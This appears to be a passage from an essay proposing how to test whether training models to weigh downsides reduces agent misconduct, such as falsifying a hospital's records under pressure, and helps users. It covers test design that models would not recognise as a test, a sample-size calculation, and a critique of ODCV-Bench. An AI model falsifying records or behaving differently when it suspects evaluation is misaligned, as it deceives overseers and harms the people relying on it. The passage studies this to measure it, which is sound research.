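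The agent tasks should be unlike anything in training, and each should have a matching task without the pressure. Some should resemble ordinary work closely enough that a model has little reason to suspect a test. The rule should protect people in some tasks and harm them in others, so that obeying it doesn't automatically count as good judgement. An agent that does nothing will never falsify a record, so researchers should also measure how much useful work each version completes.

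Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in misconduct from 20% to 15%, each version needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.15 \times 0.85)}{(0.2 - 0.15)^2} \approx 900$$

independent runs. ODCV-Bench provides 80 per model, and they aren't fully independent because each workplace appears twice.

To measure the effect on users, researchers would randomly assign people facing real decisions to one of the versions and follow them for months. For someone like the nurse, they could record whether she later ran into a serious problem that the assistant could have mentioned, whether she had to reverse her decision, and how her father's care went. Asking only whether she liked the advice would measure approval again.

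If the version that explains downsides did better than the other two on agent tasks and with users, developers would have good reason to reward weighing downsides in training. If the version that only names downsides did just as well, the extra effort of grading explanations would be hard to justify. If users benefited but the agents behaved no better, the criteria would be worth keeping for advice, but developers would need a separate way to find out whether an agent will falsify the hospital's records.
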